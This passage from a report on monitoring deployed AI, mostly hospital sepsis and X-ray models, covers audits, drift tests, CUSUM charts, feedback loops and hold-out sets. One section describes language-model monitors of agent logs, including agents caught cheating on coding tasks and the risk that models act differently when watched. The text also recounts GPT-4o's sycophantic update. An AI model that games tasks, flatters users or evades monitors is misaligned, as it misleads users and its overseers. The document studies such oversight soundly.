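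The remedy is to check a random sample of the patients the model did not flag. Suppose the hospital samples 5% of its 436 unflagged patients each day, about 22 people, and clinicians who cannot see the model's scores judge each case against the agreed definition of sepsis. Four of the 436 have sepsis that the model missed, so the audit finds 0.2 misses a day on average. If sensitivity falls to 65%, the model misses seven patients a day and the audit finds 0.35. Over 60 days, the audit would then find about 21 misses instead of 12. If sensitivity had not changed, it would find 21 or more only about 1% of the time. Daily alerts would fall from 64 to 61, well within their normal variation of about seven either way.

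The audit also lets the hospital estimate sensitivity. Twelve misses in a 5% sample imply about 240 in all. With 960 hits over the same 60 days, that gives a sensitivity of 80%. But an estimate based on 12 misses is imprecise, and even after the hospital has reviewed some 1,300 charts, the true figure could be between about 70% and 89%.

The audit can find more misses by sampling unevenly. Suppose three of the four daily misses are among the 86 patients who score just below the cut-off. Auditing 17 of those patients and 5 of the other 350 finds about 0.6 misses a day, three times as many as an even sample of the same size. The analyst then has to weight each miss by the inverse of its chance of being sampled, so one miss among the 350 counts as 70. Uneven sampling works poorly if a fault pushes septic patients down to very low scores, because the audit samples few patients in that range.

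Audits matter most when no person sees the cases. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and the UK is short of radiologists. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider letting software issue the report whenever it judges an X-ray normal. Departments now find errors partly through discrepancy audits of radiologists' reports, which are no longer possible once radiologists stop reporting these X-rays. They suggest that radiologists instead report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. They argue that adverse-event reports would probably not be enough, because people seldom file them for medical devices.

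This is a proposal by clinicians and researchers, not NHS policy, and UK radiation rules currently prohibit autonomous reporting because they require a human operator to sign every report. The article doesn't specify the sample size, which is difficult to choose because the software rarely misses an abnormality. Studies that Nash and colleagues cite found sensitivities above 99%, with specificities of 28% to 67%. If software with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity reads 10,000 X-rays, half of them abnormal, it reports 2,550 as normal, 50 of them wrongly. A 5% audit of those 2,550 finds two or three of the errors. If sensitivity drops to 98%, the number of errors doubles, but the audit still finds only about five.

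Radiologists would also need to agree on what "normal" means, since studies have defined it differently. Randomly allocating normal X-rays to radiologists might have a side benefit, though, because those who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

### Tests on the inputs

Inputs are available immediately, so many monitoring tools compare recent inputs with a reference period and raise an alarm if the two differ. The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, sorts a variable into bins and compares the shares:

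$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of reference cases in bin $i$ and $a_i$ is the share of recent ones. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2. Suppose the hospital uses only two bins, patients over 65 and everyone else, and the older group grows from 40% to 55% of the total. The index is then 0.09, so this considerable change would raise no alarm.

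The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of earlier patients had a lactate value below some level and 42% of recent ones do, the largest gap is at least 0.12. With 500 recent patients and a large reference group, a gap above 0.06 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time.

Both methods take one variable at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all of them together, using a function $k$ that scores how similar two patients are:

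$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within the old group and within the new one, and the third is the similarity between the groups. If the groups come from the same distribution, the result is zero apart from sampling noise. Analysts can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and treat success as a sign of drift.

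These methods differ a great deal in practice. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five of them over 30 simulated days on US census data with 14 variables. When nothing had changed, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 12 days with batches of 150, on 1.6 days with batches of 200, and on none with batches of 300 or more. This roughly matches theory. With ten bins and a large reference group, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size. For 50 cases that is 0.18, close to the limit of 0.2.

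The KS test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and caught up to 90% of the days with real drift. MMD, at its default settings, caught almost no drift. However, the KS test's false alarm rate looks too low, because fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Singh reports identical results with and without a correction for multiple tests, which suggests that the software had already applied one.

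Detector results on census data are also a poor guide to how well detectors work in a hospital ward. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, compared detectors on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They first introduced artificial changes, such as random noise and swapped variables, and tried many combinations of tests. The best combination applied MMD to the outputs of a model trained on the reference data instead of to the raw inputs. MMD did badly in one study and best in another, which suggests that a hospital should test a detector on its own data before relying on it.

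Subasri and colleagues then tested the best-performing method on real changes. It detected differences between academic and community hospitals and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Model performance suffered mainly in certain groups of patients. After the change in BNP testing, the mortality model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Comparing the COVID-19 period as a whole with earlier data showed no shift, but a rolling 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

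Batch size also mattered in *AEGIS*, which describes an infrastructure for governing medical AI. Its developers ran corrected KS tests on 34 variables and tested whether the resulting drift score could distinguish one hospital's patients from another's. The score's AUROC was 0.82 with batches of 25 patients and 1.00 with batches of 100. At the lower of two preset alarm levels, it caught every cross-hospital batch once batches reached 500 patients, with no false alarms in 100 same-hospital batches. Gradual change within one hospital would be harder to detect than the difference between two hospitals.

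Even a perfect drift detector would only partly answer the hospital's question, because inputs can change without causing harm. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services in Israel that uses 48 inputs to select chronic patients for nurses to follow up. Clalit's monitoring caught a shift in one input, the blood enzyme LDH. The team reran the model with and without a correction, and the account implies that the shift made little difference because LDH carried little weight. Two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test without causing a detectable shift.

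Harm can also occur without visible drift. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the unsupervised monitors gave a reliable signal. The invented hospital is vulnerable to this because only 4% of its patients are septic. If all of them started to look different, the KS gap across all 500 patients could widen by at most 0.04, and a daily test would probably not detect the change.

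For this reason, the fast entry in the monitoring plan tracks one specific input, the share of lactate results that arrive. Unlike a high MMD score, a missing lactate result has an obvious cause to look for and someone who can fix it. *Validation is not enough* uses similar measures, such as missing inputs and late data, to detect changes that come from how staff work.

### The cumulative sum chart

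Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can track misses with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The chart accumulates evidence from one patient to the next, whereas comparing each week's misses with a limit ignores the evidence from earlier weeks.

The hospital first chooses the two situations it wants to tell apart, here a sensitivity of 80% and a sensitivity of 65%. Each septic patient is a hit or a miss. A miss has a probability of 0.20 in the good situation and 0.35 in the bad one, so it counts as evidence of decline. A hit counts slightly against decline. The points are the logarithms of the ratios:

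$$w_{\text{miss}} = \ln\frac{0.35}{0.20} = +0.56, \qquad w_{\text{hit}} = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.80} = -0.21$$

After each patient the analyst adds the points to the running total, and resets it to zero if it goes negative:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t)$$

The alarm goes off when the total reaches 4. The total can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long good period would make it negative and it would then take more misses to set off the alarm.

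At a sensitivity of 65%, the total climbs by an average of 0.061 a patient (0.35 × 0.56 − 0.65 × 0.21, before rounding). At 80% it tends to fall by 0.054. With an alarm level $h$, the standard approximation gives the average number of septic patients before an alarm:

$$N_{\text{detect}} \approx \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{0.061}, \qquad N_{\text{false}} \approx \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{0.054}$$

For $h = 4$, the chart takes about 50 septic patients to detect the fall and gives a false alarm about every 900. With 20 septic patients a day, it detects the fall in about two and a half days and gives a false alarm about every 45 days. The true waits are both somewhat longer, because the approximation ignores overshoot, the amount by which the final miss carries the total past 4.

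A false alarm every six or seven weeks may be more than the staff will tolerate. Raising the alarm level to 6 lengthens the interval to about a year, and detection still takes only about four days. That looks like a good trade, although each extra day of a real decline means three more missed patients. The chart can also fail to detect small declines promptly. It climbs steadily only when the miss rate is above 27%, so a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 25% could go on for a long time without an alarm.

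These figures assume that the hospital learns every outcome immediately. If it relies on the 5% audit, it finds 0.2 misses a day before the fall and 0.35 after. The equivalent chart, again with an alarm at 4, then takes about 66 days to detect the fall, during which the model misses nearly 200 extra patients. Lowering the alarm level to 2 cuts the delay to about 25 days but causes a false alarm roughly every four months. Larger audits or faster diagnoses would help more than any change to the statistical method.

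### The FAMOS trial

A CUSUM chart can also track a system's outputs when the correct answers are unknown. The FAMOS trial did this with two commercial products that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. Luis and colleagues ran 898 old X-rays through the platform at one NHS trust and 564 at another to simulate live use. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

For each finding, such as an enlarged aorta, a statistical model used the patient's age and sex to predict the probability that the AI would report it. The team then used one chart to track evidence that the odds of a report had doubled, and another to track evidence that they had halved. No formula gives the alarm limit when the predicted probability varies from patient to patient, so the team simulated 5,000 runs of stable software and set each chart's limit to give a false alarm in about 5% of them.

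Most findings were stable at the one trust with surviving data. Four charts signalled, three for one product and one for the other. If the two products had 40 findings between them, each charted in both directions, chance alone would produce about four signals. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance.

The platform also flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, and the team report that 90% of these had quality problems, mostly poor positioning. The number flagged is not very informative by itself, because the method sets its limit at a level that about 10% of images exceed.

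The third part of the trial tracked how often readers agreed with the AI. Four readers at each trust reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months and accepted or rejected the AI's findings. Agreement stayed level at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70% to about 83%, according to the fitted model, although no single reader crossed the control limits. Those readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the software was right. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations without ground truth, as its authors say.

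The trial shows that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring across several products. It did not measure how many faults the charts would catch, because nobody planted any in the software.

### Looking every day, and at every group

An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. A hospital that runs a fresh test every day for a month has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed. Staff who get used to false alarms will start to ignore the alarms.

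Sequential tests solve the problem, and the newer ones are easiest to understand as bets. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets that the model's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 65%. Each miss multiplies the money by 1.75 (0.35/0.20) and each hit multiplies it by 0.8125 (0.65/0.80). If sensitivity is still 80%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.75 + 0.8 × 0.8125 = 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. The hospital can therefore check the total after every patient and raise an alarm at £20, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life.

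The points added to the CUSUM chart are the logarithms of the same multipliers. But the chart's floor at zero is like topping the gambler back up to £1 after every losing streak, and with unlimited top-ups he eventually reaches any target. Without them, almost nothing is left of the original £1 after 60 good days, and if sensitivity then falls to 65%, the bet takes about eight weeks to reach £20. One fix is to start fresh bets at intervals.

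*What Changed?* (2026) tested a betting method in ten runs on synthetic data streams. The method gave no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect real changes, whereas repeated ordinary tests raised confident but nearly random alarms in borderline cases. An older detector called ADWIN had a false-alarm rate of 18% and missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream. Some older detectors gave false alarms at every setting tested. A hospital's data are messier than these streams, but the betting method's guarantee comes from mathematics rather than from the experiment, and it holds only if the assumed sensitivity of 80% was correct.

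Monitoring many groups further increases the number of false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per look is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it makes each test less sensitive. Splitting the data also slows detection. If the hospital keeps a separate CUSUM chart for each of ten wards, with two septic patients a day on each, it needs 25 days instead of two and a half to notice a fall confined to one ward. Together, the ten charts still give a false alarm about every 45 days.

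There may be no usable test for small groups. *KAISEN* (2026) audited simulated models for 16 diseases, with 12,000 synthetic patients for each. Detecting a gap of five percentage points in error rates between two groups required roughly 8,000 patients per group. The median group had 308 and the smallest had 30. The audit measured an average gap of 11 points between age groups, and the gap was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age gap it could reliably detect was 33 points, so the lack of a significant result provided almost no evidence that the models treated age groups equally.

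A hospital can respond by pooling data with other hospitals or by monitoring for longer. It can also choose in advance a few groups that it has reason to worry about. The worst declines in Toronto were in particular diagnoses, which is a reason to do at least that much.

### Language models that watch text and actions

Before a hospital can chart an agent's behavior, someone has to assess it, but 10,000 tasks a month are too many for people to read. Deployers increasingly have a second language model read the log and flag anything that looks wrong.

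The gate in the monitoring plan blocks single actions that break a rule, such as writing to the live code tables. Pan and colleagues recommend adding a trajectory monitor, which looks for problems in sequences of steps that each seem ordinary. The invented hospital's agent, for example, might read a code table, copy it, look up an engineer's account and request new credentials. Each step could belong to a legitimate task, but the sequence has little to do with the agent's task of checking a link between two computers. The monitor should compare the target and purpose of each action with what the task authorises, rather than search for suspicious commands. According to studies that Pan and colleagues cite, rules and a trajectory monitor together can support a quick rollback, but it remains difficult to work out from the log what went wrong and where.

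A monitor that checks text can compare a generated patient summary with the record and flag a drug that appears in only one of them. It can also detect a missing source or two statements that contradict each other. It is much less likely to catch an error in the record, because a summary that repeats the error agrees with the record.

Some monitors also read the model's written reasoning. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read an agent's reasoning caught more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. Rao and colleagues quote the same researchers as saying that the early signs are promising but that more work is needed on how to build such monitors. They also mention a "monitorability tax", meaning that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable. However, the reasoning is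 not a reliable record. Pan and colleagues warn that a model may produce a fluent explanation after the fact, and may behave differently if it detects that someone is watching.

The most useful error rates for a monitor are the share of serious actions it misses and the share of harmless ones it flags. Pan and colleagues add the time it takes to detect and contain a problem, and the proportion of unsafe actions stopped before they have any outside effect. Suppose ten of the agent's 10,000 monthly tasks include a forbidden action, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It catches nine, misses one and raises about 100 false alarms, so about 8% of its alerts are correct.

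The false-alarm rate is easy to measure because people can review the 109 flagged tasks, but misses are much harder to measure. A random 5% audit of the unflagged tasks means reading almost 500 logs a month, and it would find the one missed action in about one month out of 20. The audit that works for sepsis fails here because the failures are 40 times rarer.

Deployers therefore have to plant failures. The hospital's security team could write 100 forbidden tasks, run them in the test copy and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90, the true detection rate for tasks of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. That estimate may not hold for kinds of failure the team didn't think of, but adding every real failure to the set helps over time. The hospital also has to repeat the test whenever a supplier updates the monitor's underlying model.

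A second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same forbidden actions as the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of forbidden actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same tasks, so two copies of one monitor could together miss nearly as much as one copy alone. The team can measure how much two monitors miss together by running both on the 100 planted tasks and counting the ones that neither catches.

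## When the system changes the data it is judged by

The charts in the invented hospital compare each alert with what later happened to the patient. But the hospital bought the model so that nurses and doctors would act on its alerts. If they act well, they prevent sepsis in some flagged patients, and those patients' alerts then look like false alarms in the records.

Suppose early treatment prevents half of the 16 cases that the model flags each day. The hospital then records 12 septic patients a day instead of 20, and the model flagged eight of them. The table compares this with a real fall in sensitivity to 65%.

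| Patients per day | At the start | Treatment prevents half the flagged cases | The model gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sepsis recorded | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Flagged, no sepsis recorded | 48 | 56 | 48 |
| Not flagged, sepsis recorded | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 65% |
| Measured precision | 25% | 12.5% | 21% |

In the middle column, the model is as good as ever and prevents eight cases of sepsis a day. Yet its measured sensitivity is almost the same as the failing model's, and its measured precision is lower. The CUSUM chart would raise an alarm after about five days. A committee that looked only at these figures might switch the model off.

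The number of misses distinguishes the two situations because it stays at four when treatment works and rises to seven when the model gets worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that, in general, if a model influences care only through its alerts, the share of unflagged patients who stay well doesn't change. The slow indicator in the monitoring plan counts misses, so it would stay at 28 a week and cause no false alarm. But the condition fails if nurses check patients less carefully when there is no alert, and misses also rise if more septic patients arrive.

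Alerts may cause the opposite distortion at the same time by prompting the tests that get a patient labelled as septic, and a hospital can't assume that the two distortions cancel out.

### Performative prediction and retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the word "performative" for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a simple form for yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome $y$ depends on both the patient's data $x$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$:

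$$y \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(p^*(x,\hat{y})\big)$$

This means that $y$ is 1 with probability $p^*(x,\hat{y})$. The prediction is performative if changing $\hat{y}$ changes that probability for the same patient. In the invented hospital, the average risk of the flagged group is 25% without alerts and 12.5% with them. Lending has the same problem, because charging a risky borrower a high interest rate can make default more likely.

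Retraining on misleading data can make a model worse. Suppose the developer retrains the sepsis model on last year's records and sets the cut-off at a risk of 20%. The 64 patients flagged each day now appear to have a 12.5% risk, so the new version doesn't flag them. They are treated later, so all 16 cases occur again, and the next retraining brings the alerts back. If each version is trained only on records from when the previous one was in use, the hospital alternates between versions that flag these patients and versions that don't.

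Retraining can also settle down. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_s = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_s)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $D(\theta_s)$ is the data that arise when model $\theta_s$ is in use, and $\ell$ measures the prediction error. Earlier theory showed that retraining reaches such a point if the model has little influence on the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the theory to strong influence. He assumes that some part of the outcome, however small, doesn't depend on the model, and uses this "stable signal" to explain why retraining settles.

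A stable model may still be a poor guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, where doctors treat in proportion to the score. If the score settled at 30%, doctors would give a moderate treatment, the true risk would be 30%, and the score would be accurate. But the patient would get less treatment than their untreated risk of 50% calls for.

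In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the effect of retraining. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% in specificity after one retraining. It lost 8% to 15% when they built it after a kidney-injury model was already in use, because use of the kidney-injury model had changed the records. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's accuracy.

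The newer simulations by Ansari and colleagues show that measured accuracy can fall without any retraining. They took a published model and its patient records, marked additional flagged patients as treated, and removed some of those patients' bad outcomes. The AUROC dropped significantly, though the predictions were the same. In a separate simulation, raising the share of treated patients by 16 percentage points made sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was, and precision about 65% lower. Both teams chose the treatment effects themselves, so the problem could be quite different in size in a real hospital.

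### Forecasts that make themselves true

A model can also look accurate because of the harm it causes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. The same happens to similar patients, and retraining on these deaths lowers the prediction to 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the records can't show it, because none of them receives it.

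van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when ordinary accuracy checks miss this kind of harm. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps.

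Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When the centre treats everyone, the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast tumours go untreated and 20 more of them die within six months. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

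The proof covers a simple case in which a yes-or-no feature splits the patients into two groups whose proportions stay the same. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. In this case, whether a change in AUROC is a good sign depends on the outcome and the old treatment policy.

| What the model predicts | Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
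|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| A bad outcome | High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome | Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the last row. If that model were also losing accuracy for another reason, such as a change in the patients, the two effects could offset each other and the AUROC would look stable while patients were being harmed.

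van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. If a calibrated model stays calibrated once doctors base treatment on it, then in each group either the treatment stayed the same or the change had no effect. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for fast tumours, but only 20% of those patients now survive. The sepsis model predicts a 25% risk for its flagged group, but only 12.5% develop sepsis. Both models have lost calibration, one because patients did worse and the other because they did better. A hospital therefore has to monitor patients' outcomes and treatment as well as the model's accuracy.

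Few hospitals fit the table exactly. Doctors treated some septic patients before any model arrived, so the old policy for sepsis was neither "everyone" nor "no one". The authors also suggest that successful treatment might help explain poor results such as those in the 2021 Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model. It is unlikely to be the main explanation in that study, because the model missed 1,709 cases. Its true sensitivity could have been 60% only if treatment had prevented about 1,700 flagged cases, or two out of three.

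### The GPT-4o update

People's reactions to a system can also become part of its training and its tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

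A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. In training, reward signals rate the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers with high ratings. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited excessive agreement.

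The tests before release mostly looked good. In a small A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured excessive agreement. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

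The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they were unlikely to expose a fault that such ratings had helped to cause. The expert testers judged the answers by a different standard, OpenAI's written principles for the model. But they had no score to set against the test results, and OpenAI gave their impressions too little weight.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had some form of the update for about four days after the full release. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results look good, to test for excessive agreement, and sometimes to add an "alpha"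 phase in which volunteers try the model.

A language model that checks another model's output can create a similar blind spot. If the checker blocks a patient summary before a doctor sees it, nobody learns whether the summary was correct. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review samples of both rejected and accepted outputs.

### Records, silent copies and staged release

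The most basic remedy is to record what staff did after each alert, and when. Vaid and colleagues concluded that hospitals may have to record their use of models for prediction to remain viable. If the invented hospital's log shows that many patients counted as "false alarms" received antibiotics within an hour, the drop in precision looks less worrying. Balcarcel and colleagues likewise argue that if clinicians follow a model closely and its accuracy seems to fall, the model may be succeeding.

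Such records take staff time to keep and still don't show which patients would have become septic without treatment. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) add in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that most UK health care settings lack the digital systems to keep them, and that nobody can say exactly how much a score influenced a doctor's decision. Adding treatment to the model as an input can make the problem worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk and raise the scores of patients whom the treatment has just protected.

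Another remedy is to run a silent copy, a version of the model that scores every patient without showing anyone the results. Before launch this gives clean data, as in the silent trial in Massachusetts, but patients get no benefit from the alerts in the meantime. Once another version is live, treatment prompted by its alerts changes the outcomes used to judge the copy. Suppose a silent new version also catches 16 of the 20 septic patients, 12 of whom the live version flags too. Treatment prevents half of those 12 cases, so the records include six of them plus the four that only the new version catches. The new version appears to catch 10 of 12, or 83%, compared with 67% for the live one, so the hospital might replace the live version even though the two are equally good.

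A staged release avoids this by comparing patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy. The hospital introduces the model on some wards before others, ideally in random order. If five of its ten wards have the model, those five record 42 septic patients a week, while the other five record 70. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best way to show that a model is safe is a randomised trial of this general kind, in which some caregivers have the model and others don't.

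The drawback is that the remaining wards must wait, and a real effect would probably be smaller and take longer to detect. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a full trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, argues that a new definition of sepsis during a trial would cause "catastrophic confounding". That seems too strong, because the new definition would apply to wards with and without the model. A more serious limitation for monitoring is that the comparison ends once every ward has the model. OpenAI's A/B test, which was a small staged release, also shows that the hospital has to compare the right outcome.

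### Correcting for treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without the model. In their formulas, $D$ means recorded sepsis, $A$ means an alert, $\bar{A}$ means no alert, and CE is the change in the share of septic patients that the model causes:

$$\text{precision} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{\text{CE}}{P(A)}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{P(D \mid \bar{A})\,P(\bar{A})}{P(D) - \text{CE}}$$

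In the invented hospital, the share of septic patients drops from 4% to 2.4%, so CE is −0.016. The correction recovers the true precision, 0.125 + 0.016/0.128 = 25%, and the true sensitivity, 1 − 0.008/0.040 = 80%.

CE is hard to estimate because the hospital can't observe cases that never happened. Ansari and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the effect of treatment on the patients who receive it by the share of patients treated, before and after the model's introduction. Errors in that estimate lead to errors in the calculated sensitivity and precision. If the hospital believed that treatment prevented four cases a day instead of eight, it would calculate a sensitivity of 75% and a precision of 19%. If it believed the number was 12, it would calculate 83% and 31%.

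In the team's simulations, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and precision stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios. But the method assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and nobody can test that assumption. It also handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, while Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The study is a preprint, and the team has not yet shown that the correction works in a live deployment.

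Other forms of causal adjustment have similar drawbacks. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol for an imaginary randomised trial and then follow it as closely as they can with existing records. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Such models avoid some feedback loops from the start, but ideally need data from randomised trials. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared six monitoring procedures in simulation. The procedures performed differently, so a hospital needs to justify its choice.

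### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct way to learn what happens without alerts is to withhold some of them at random. The patients affected form a hold-out set. Their doctors don't see the score but can still give any treatment they think is needed. The hospital can use the set to measure the model's accuracy and to retrain it. Patients whose doctors saw an alert but chose not to treat them can't replace the hold-out set, because the doctors probably had reasons to think they were less ill.

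Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate how many patients such a test needs. Their own proposal is to assign predictions at random before anyone trains a model, which would be hard to justify for sepsis. The formula also works for a hospital that withholds half of its alerts by coin toss. With outcome rates of $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ in the two groups, an average of the two rates $\bar{\alpha}$, and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, each group needs about

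$$N = 7.68 \times \frac{\bar{\alpha}\,(1-\bar{\alpha})}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

patients. For rates of 25% and 12.5%, $N$ is 75. This is a bare minimum, since a test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. About nine of the 75 patients without alerts would develop sepsis that treatment could have prevented. If the alerts prevented only one flagged case in ten, each group would need about 2,200 patients, and the number of preventable cases would be about 55. A small benefit is therefore harder to detect and costs more patients their health. Some effects are too small to detect with any number of patients that a hospital could reasonably include.

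To monitor the model continuously, the hospital might withhold 5% of its alerts, or about three a day. This would cause roughly one preventable case of sepsis every two or three days. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a model and it becomes part of standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they receive.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out set. They argue that without one the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, while a hold-out set confines the harm to the people in it. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm from using a hold-out set need not grow faster than $N^{2/3}$ for a population of $N$ patients. With eight times as many patients, that harm would be about four times as large, while the harm from an inaccurate score would be eight times as large.

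Chislett and colleagues largely accept this argument for the population as a whole, but recognise that the individual patient may lose out. Random selection without consent gives the most representative data and doesn't single out any group. Selecting whole hospitals lets each doctor use everything available at that site, but creates a "postcode lottery". Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients and there may be too few. Even with a patient's consent, withholding an alert may be wrong if missing it could cause serious harm.

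Whether a hospital can justify withholding alerts at random depends on how quickly harm follows and whether the alerts are known to help. With a score for ten-year heart risk, a doctor has time to notice the danger in other ways, but sepsis can kill within days. For a sepsis model, random withholding is easiest to defend at the start, when nobody knows whether the alerts improve care and some wards have to wait for them anyway. Once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives, it would be very hard to justify still withholding them at random from patients with high scores. The hospital could still withhold some alerts just above the cut-off, where the benefit is least certain, and keep nurse-led screening in place for those patients. It would then learn less about the sickest patients, for whom it would have to rely on causal adjustment and the count of misses.

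## Learning from near misses before an accident

A count of missed sepsis cases measures harm that has already happened. Most failures harm nobody because a later barrier holds, but an organisation can still learn from them. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A precursor is an event or condition that removes some of the barriers on a known path to an accident.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The core survived because the reactor was running at only 9% power and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When the same kind of valve stuck open there in March 1979, they made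 the same mistake with the reactor at nearly full power, and about half the core melted.

### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

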